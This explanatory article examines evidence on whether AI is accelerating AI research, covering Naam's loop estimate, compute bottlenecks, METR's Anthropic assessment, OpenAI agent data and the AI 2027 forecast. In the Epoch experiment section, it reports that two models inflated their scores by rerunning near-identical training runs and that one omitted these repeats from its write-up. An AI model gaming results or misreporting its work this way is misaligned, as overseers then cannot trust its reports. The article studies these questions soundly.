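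The same problem applies to any single estimate of r, and to the 9% and 15% in Cunningham's calibration. They describe the feedback's current strength, but whether growth becomes infinite depends on its strength at every later level of capability. Generation times are easier to observe, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require AI companies to report them, especially for the longest training runs.

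## Ramez Naam's estimate that the feedback loop is too weak

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself than the nine economists calculated. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but estimates that the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks companies for better data.

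Naam's essay appeared in September 2026 on the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith (2026) summarised its arguments two months later in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Naam argued that AI can do only short pieces of the research process by itself, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, and that companies need exponentially more money and computing power to keep up the pace. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

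### What a factor of 5 to 10 means

Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues. They write the strength of the loop as a product:

strength = r × u × 6.5

Here r is the returns to research, and u is the proportional rise in research effort that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings. The 6.5 converts software efficiency gains into index points (4.5 points per doubling, divided by ln 2). The loop sustains itself when its strength is above 1.

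Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain over 16 index points, so u is (ln 4)/16. With r = 1, the loop's strength is then 0.56, and it would have to be 1.8 times as strong to reach 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale.

Naam estimates that better AI raises research effort by only 7% to 15% each time software efficiency doubles, compared with about 50% on the economists' figures. To keep up the pace, the company has to get nearly all of the extra effort by hiring people and buying chips.

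The economists also describe a second way to estimate u, and plausible inputs to it give Naam's range:

1. One more point on the index makes an AI researcher about as valuable as having 15% to 30% more copies of the old one.
2. Extra AI labour adds to research effort in proportion to its share of research spending, if the company divides its budget sensibly.
3. Suppose that share is 10%. One more point then adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort.
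4. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a strength of 0.10 to 0.20, so the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

The 10% figure is the weak point, because companies don't publish what they spend on running AI for research. The 15% to 30% range is also shaky, because it combines two studies of older models on different tasks.

The survey of engineers can lead to the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in research, because labour is only part of what research needs. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people supply a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.

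| True gain in engineers' productivity | Strengthening needed if the gain applies to all research effort | Strengthening needed if it applies to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 times | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 times | 22 times |

Naam's estimate is therefore a reasonable description of the recent past, but a poor guide to how long the loop will stay weak, because the share of research that AI does can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth also weakens the case for an explosion, because it means that total research effort grew faster than the economists assumed, so r is lower than 1 unless software improved faster too.

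If AI took over all the research and nothing else held it back, the strength of the loop would be r, which historical estimates put near 1. Full automation could therefore remove most of Naam's factor of 5 to 10, depending on what research needs besides researchers.

### Twelve-minute tasks

Naam also uses evidence from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares "time horizons" extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. An AI's time horizon, which METR is known for charting, is the length of the tasks it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person.

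The benchmarks implied that the best models on 1 September should have handled 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The gap also widened between June and October.

An AI that succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks would get through twenty in a row, or four hours' work, only about 1% of the time if failures are independent and nobody corrects them. In a real laboratory, engineers correct failures, and very little is lost when an attempt that took the AI a minute fails. The short horizons are good evidence that AI can't yet run a research project alone, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up a team that checks its work.

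Naam also lists the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, which matters a lot at high reliability. If nobody could do 10% of the tasks, an AI would have to succeed at 89% of the others to score 80%. If nobody could do 21%, even a perfect AI would fail the test at every length. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses, and METR did find in November that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

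### The compute bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results, or they might choose their experiments so well that they needed far fewer.

Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which companies raise the ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

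In this table, compute stays fixed while the number of researchers grows, and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times as many researchers | With 1,000 times as many | With a million times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | 320,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

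Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case requires if software is to improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips:

- When σ is above 1, the returns to research must exceed 1, as in the basic model.
- When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. With a share of one third, r would have to be above 3.
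- When σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from accounts and job advertisements, and the price of compute from AI chip rental rates. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it.

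They changed a lot, and the simple version of the model gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, compute would not be much of a bottleneck.

But a bigger model also needs bigger experiments. If researchers must test an idea at close to full scale, progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments the company can run. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version, which uses research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. This version gives a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

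Random error can't explain the difference, because even with the wider of the two reported margins of error, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below 1. The answer depends almost entirely on which version describes AI research correctly.

Each version has a serious problem. If the first were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ enormously. The second relies on a number that Whitfill and Wu didn't have, so they assumed that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio would cancel out, but changes in the ratio over time would not. The assumption also forces the number of frontier experiments to be constant. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong."

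Even if σ is low, an AI could also get around the bottleneck by learning more than people do from small experiments. Researchers rarely test ideas at full scale. If a run one thousandth the size of the main one reliably predicts its result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments.

Compute can hold back training as well as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped at large scale. In an extreme version, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. AI researchers could then find better algorithms that raise A to 1,000, but capability would stay at 10,000 until the company trained on more chips.

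*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that experts disagree wildly about whether such limits would block the loop. Companies could learn a lot by randomly varying how much labour and compute teams receive. As a cheaper substitute, the nine economists suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether Naam uses the right axes

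Rescaling the Epoch index would not change the estimate of the loop's strength, which weakens some critics' objection that the index is the wrong measure of progress. Suppose Epoch doubled every gap between models. A doubling of software efficiency would then add nine points instead of 4.5, but each point would speed up research half as much. The total effect on research would be the same, because the estimate uses the index only to link better software to faster research.

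The choice of axis matters much more for arguments from charts. The index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A straight line on the index can therefore represent exponential growth in effective compute, and a chart of the index against spending will tend to show diminishing returns because the scale is logarithmic. Thorstad's comparison of chess ratings with computing power had the same weakness.

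The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also summarises, found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because r can exceed 1 even as ideas get harder to find.

A better version of the critics' point is that the index averages many benchmarks, so AI might become much more useful in research without gaining many points. How much the past 16 points helped research would then be a poor guide to how much the next 16 will. Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

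### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in November 2026 that AI will soon improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In passages that Smith quotes, he recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes this progress to the fact that computers can check the answers, which lets AI practise thousands of times. He thinks computers can check results in AI research too, and that the field also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

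Patel (2026) replied to many readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One commenter said he used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. Patel conceded much of this. He said that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything, that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and that well-defined coding is a small part of that. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He has also argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job.

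Patel's forecast is consistent with these concessions because it starts from narrow progress. An AI that was good only at AI research could make the next models better at everything, as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly every task. He expects such AI to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models.

Cindy Wu, another critic, answered that deciding what to measure is harder than raising a score. Much of the work of building AGI, she said, is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't game. Patel offered several measures that he thinks would meet that standard: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argued that good learning methods spread beyond the task they were made for. Engineers invented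 the transformer to improve translation, and today's language models are built on it.

Wu had also complained that Patel took it for granted that AI would produce the necessary data. Patel had looked into this with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, by comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that in pre-training, the stage where a model learns to predict text, better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the gain in data came from better filtering and from AI-generated text. Patel takes this as good news for his forecast, because machine-learning researchers can do such work without being experts in anything else. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that filtering may be a one-time gain, and they think data for later stages of training is a better candidate for automation.

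Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest on the time and computing power needed to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with very little of either, but to check that a new training method works on the largest models, a company may have to train one, which takes months and many chips. The result is as objective as a proof, but the AI gets far fewer chances to practise. Patel is probably right that AI can learn to do this research well, and his date depends heavily on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

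His forecast also doesn't need a self-sustaining loop. About six years separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, so he is predicting a sixfold speed-up that lasts for a year. A large enough one-off jump in research effort could produce this before diminishing returns set in. In the basic model with λ and β both equal to 1, if software efficiency triples each year at today's pace, six years of software progress is a 729-fold gain.

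| Strength of the loop | One-off rise in research effort needed to fit six years of software progress into one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 660 times |
| 0.15 (the middle of Naam's range) | 290 times |
| 0.56 (the economists' inputs) | 36 times |
| 1 | 6 times |

So Naam could be right about the loop and Patel right about the coming years. A 290-fold rise in effort is large, but AI researchers are easy to copy. Without extra compute, that rise would take about 900 times as many researchers if σ is 2.58 and 84,000 times as many if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers would be enough.

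### Smith's doubt that the explosion matters

Smith says he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and has come to think that people who worry about AI safety argue about it too much. In his preface to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will soon be superhuman in most or all. He expects that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens first.

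Naam's argument implies that even steady progress requires outside inputs to keep growing. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year and r is 1, research effort must also triple every year. With a loop strength of 0.56, AI supplies enough of that increase that outside inputs need to grow only 1.6-fold a year. In the middle of Naam's range, they must grow about 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 500,000-fold by 2040. Cheaper chips would cover part of that growth, but no company could keep increasing its hiring and buying at such a rate. If Naam is right about the loop, progress is likely to slow well before 2040.

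Smith's conclusion can hold even if AI progress slows considerably. At half the present pace, the fourteen years to 2040 would still bring seven years' worth of progress, which is more than the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6. People who plan for very capable AI only if they expect an intelligence explosion are making a mistake.

But the speed of the change matters even if the end result is the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect a sudden acceleration to make it harder for workers to adjust and to leave less time to find out whether a new system is safe. It would also magnify small differences between rivals. A company three months ahead of its competitors has a modest lead today, but if AI research ran ten times faster, that lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would face twenty years of change before the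 law passed.

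## Measurements of AI research speeding up at AI companies

In September 2026 Naam asked AI companies for better data on how much AI speeds up their research. Some of it appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment, says that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

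METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a computer program or a language model can grade the result. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

### How METR measured the pace

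The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before, and got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and that someone who looks only at public models, leaving out the unreleased ones, could still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump.

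When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Because the index is logarithmic, doubling the number of points gained in a year squares the growth factor they represent. If Anthropic's version has the same scale as Epoch's, a company that goes from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 30 has gone from tenfold yearly growth in effective compute to hundredfold.

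But a single ratio can't show whether the pace is still rising. If all of Anthropic's engineers had started using good coding agents in the same month, progress might have doubled in speed and then held steady. Over twelve months of noisy scores, that would look much like the start of a runaway loop. METR's result counts against Naam's remark that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but it doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself.

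METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and without AI the pace would now be 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The most important parts of the work still need people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a METR passage saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the core of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

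### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

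Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not the reasoning about its cause. This matters most for the compute bottleneck. METR found nothing that looked likely to stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, whereas Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the bottleneck had supported opposite conclusions. Data from inside a leading company could help decide between them, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even the unredacted data might not settle the question, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed on some points.

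There are other reasons for some caution. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

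### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential version was less definite. That version's central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from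 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. Because Anthropic's claim was partly a forecast, it did not go as far as that of Cotra, who read METR's measurements as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

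### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger boost to the people doing the research. Her calculation has three steps:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. It must improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
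2. Software research needs labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research effort is the square root of their product. With no extra compute, raising effort two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace from dropping. After several months of this, Cotra's estimate is about tenfold.

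She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Similarly, Anthropic's staff say that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, up from the fourfold gain Cunningham and colleagues used.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, because of its sample size, its wording and how hard it is for people to judge how much AI helps them. The second step is also sensitive to labour's share of research effort. If that share is only a third, as the salary figures suggested, the square becomes a cube and researchers would need a boost of 8 to 27 times. If compute is a strict bottleneck, no boost to labour would be enough, so either METR's 80% is too high or AI has helped researchers get more out of each experiment.

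The third step implies that if AI stopped getting better at research, progress should gradually slow again. So if the doubled pace lasts for several more years without faster growth in compute, AI's contribution must have kept growing.

### What OpenAI has published about its agents

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, but less about the effect on progress. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

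Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing power a day on AI agents. According to Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a person in the research organisation worked. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours making a discovery.

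*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents working without human help were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. These results come from a second OpenAI post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) and subtitled "The jagged frontier".

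Researchers choose which tasks to give agents and probably hold back those they expect an agent to fail, so the results may overstate what agents can do. The Rundown AI noted two other limits in the September data. OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

In one case that comes closer to AI building AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from what The Decoder describes as a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. However, Sol was training a smaller model with methods that people already understood, which is easier than finding a way to train a model better than itself.

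OpenAI does not treat these figures as a measure of overall progress. It expects the pace of research to lag behind them, because the work has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities and judge the results.

### Epoch's test of invention

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do the parts of research that OpenAI leaves to people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first, in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Epoch then compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That method came from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen.

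Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after equal training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Epoch's full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives Fable 5's result as 2%, which is too small to count as an improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up. Someone at Epoch had to check every result, which used up some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

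Newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried too but gave up after several failed experiments. So models struggled both to come up with the idea and to make it work once it was known.

The test covers one method in one area of AI research. It also compares the models only with researchers who succeeded, while many research teams try things that don't work, and nobody writes about them. The 15% therefore shows that the models did worse than the successful researchers, but not how they compare with a typical team. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and the same 3,000 hours, and measure how often they matched the published method.

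### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents a more open task: answering the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit to run itself, time on AI chips and full use of the internet to write a paper on each. The original authors then graded the results.

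They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments badly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven specialist collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

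The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

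That last result could mean the weakness is temporary. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, companies could use its verdicts to train AI that does better research. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues note that their study covers only two questions and five runs, including two pilots and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol that failed in nearly all the same ways. They also note that the graders, who had answered the same questions by their own methods, knew that AI had written the papers. Stronger models have come out since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe abilities that are also becoming harder to measure.

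The company Prime Intellect saw a similar pattern in a contest with a clear score, where agents try to train a small language model as fast as possible. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. In earlier work with the same kind of contest, agents beat the human baseline by searching through many settings, so they can beat it without a new idea.

### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

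AI can greatly speed up some stages of research while barely changing others. Suppose that in a ten-week project, coding, running experiments and writing up take 5.5 weeks, and choosing what to test and judging the results take the other 4.5. If AI makes the first group of tasks ten times faster and doesn't change the second, the project takes 0.55 + 4.5 weeks, or about five. Engineers would correctly report a tenfold gain on their tasks, and a test of research judgement would show no gain, while the whole project would finish about twice as fast.

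| Share of time in stages that AI doesn't speed up | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 45% | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 60% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

In the 45% case, the slow stages take up about 89% of the shortened project, so speeding up coding further would save almost no time. A second doubling would have to come from better or quicker judgement, which Epoch and Kirgis tested. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year, holds only if AI speeds up the slow stages too.

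Figures for code output don't show which row of the table applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In the online discussion of METR researcher Kwa's post about this figure, one reader considered a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If each result needs a fixed amount of both kinds of work, the team's code output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work took up no more than an eighth of the engineers' time, or that they now write more code for each result, perhaps to test ideas they would once have dropped.

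Testing more ideas can partly make up for poor judgement. If one in five of a skilled researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI's does, the AI can find as many good ideas by testing ten times as many. That requires ten times as many experiments, so the compute bottleneck limits this approach.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI progress comes from open-ended research and how much comes from raising a well-defined score. If most of it comes from raising scores, judgement is a small part of the work, and failures like those in these two experiments would do little to slow the loop.

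### What insiders expect

Before most of this evidence existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting researchers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building, and the interviews can't show how much each of these influenced their views.

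Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who told the IMF that the singularity had begun, has estimated at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. His estimate is consistent with OpenAI's target of March 2028, though neither is a measurement. Both also allow for the process to remain incomplete for at least another year.

This makes it hard to accept Sam Altman's claim in July that the singularity had arrived, if "singularity" means a break in history that follows an intelligence explosion. Two months later, his company was still working toward an automated researcher and admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Altman's claim is easier to defend if he meant only that AI is now speeding up its own development.

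### Measurements that would settle the question

More data of the present kind might not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that people with different assumptions about research can fit the same evidence into opposite forecasts. For example, they can read a doubled pace of research as the last easy gain before a bottleneck or as the first step of an explosion. CSET therefore wants companies to share more evidence about how far their internal automation has gone.

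The most useful indicators are those on which the two sides would bet differently.

| Measurement | Latest result | What would point to a self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | The pace keeps rising, with no faster growth in compute |
| Research tasks that agents finish without help | 46% at two to four hours, at OpenAI | Nearly all, including projects that last weeks |
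| Share of an unseen human method's gain | 15% and 2% | 100% or more, over many different methods |
| Experts' verdicts on open-ended research | Two rejections | Regular acceptances from reviewers who don't know the author |

A breakdown by stage would also help, because one number for a whole company can hide the stage that slows the rest. "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. If a similar list of AI research tasks showed that people were spending a growing share of their time on a few tasks that AI couldn't do, a plateau would be likely, but the case for a bottleneck would be much weaker if those tasks were disappearing too. METR has seen Anthropic's data on bottlenecks, but its published assessment gives no figures for individual stages of training.

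## Two forecasts of April 2025 compared with what happened

Two teams published opposing forecasts about a year and a half before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did.

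### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a forecasting group to write the scenario. The chain of events in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
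| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

These dates come from an ending in which the company races ahead. The forecast also includes an ending in which people slow down, so human decisions still matter a great deal in it.

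To estimate each gap, they asked how long people would need to cross it without AI's help and then divided by the speed-up from AI. For example, they thought people alone would take about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They assumed that AI would make this work 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end, with the multiplier rising exponentially in between. The time needed is then

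(42/5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 4.2 months

"AI 2027" allows for the compute bottleneck. In its scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human and thinks 50 times as fast, but algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as normal because the supply of chips limits experiments.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated the date of the superhuman coder by extending METR's trend in time horizons. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability in March 2025 and assumed that it doubled in 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, and Lifland thought ten years. They gave weights of 40% and 45% to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows what these assumptions imply, leaving out smaller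 adjustments for cost, speed and help from AI.

| Horizon needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | never | December 2028 |

The right-hand column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, because infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5/(1 − 0.9)). On that assumption, it hardly matters how capable a superhuman coder has to be, so the forecast depends mainly on whether the doublings really get shorter. The forecasters gave two reasons to think they do. Going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and horizons had recently grown faster, though there were few data points for this.

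Their other method started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. A coding error in this method exaggerated how much AI would help along the way and moved the median by about nine months.

The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year, not their median. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have a later median if it has a long tail of late dates. Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave 2033. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Most of its authors therefore expected somewhat slower progress than in the story.

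### Invention, products and adoption

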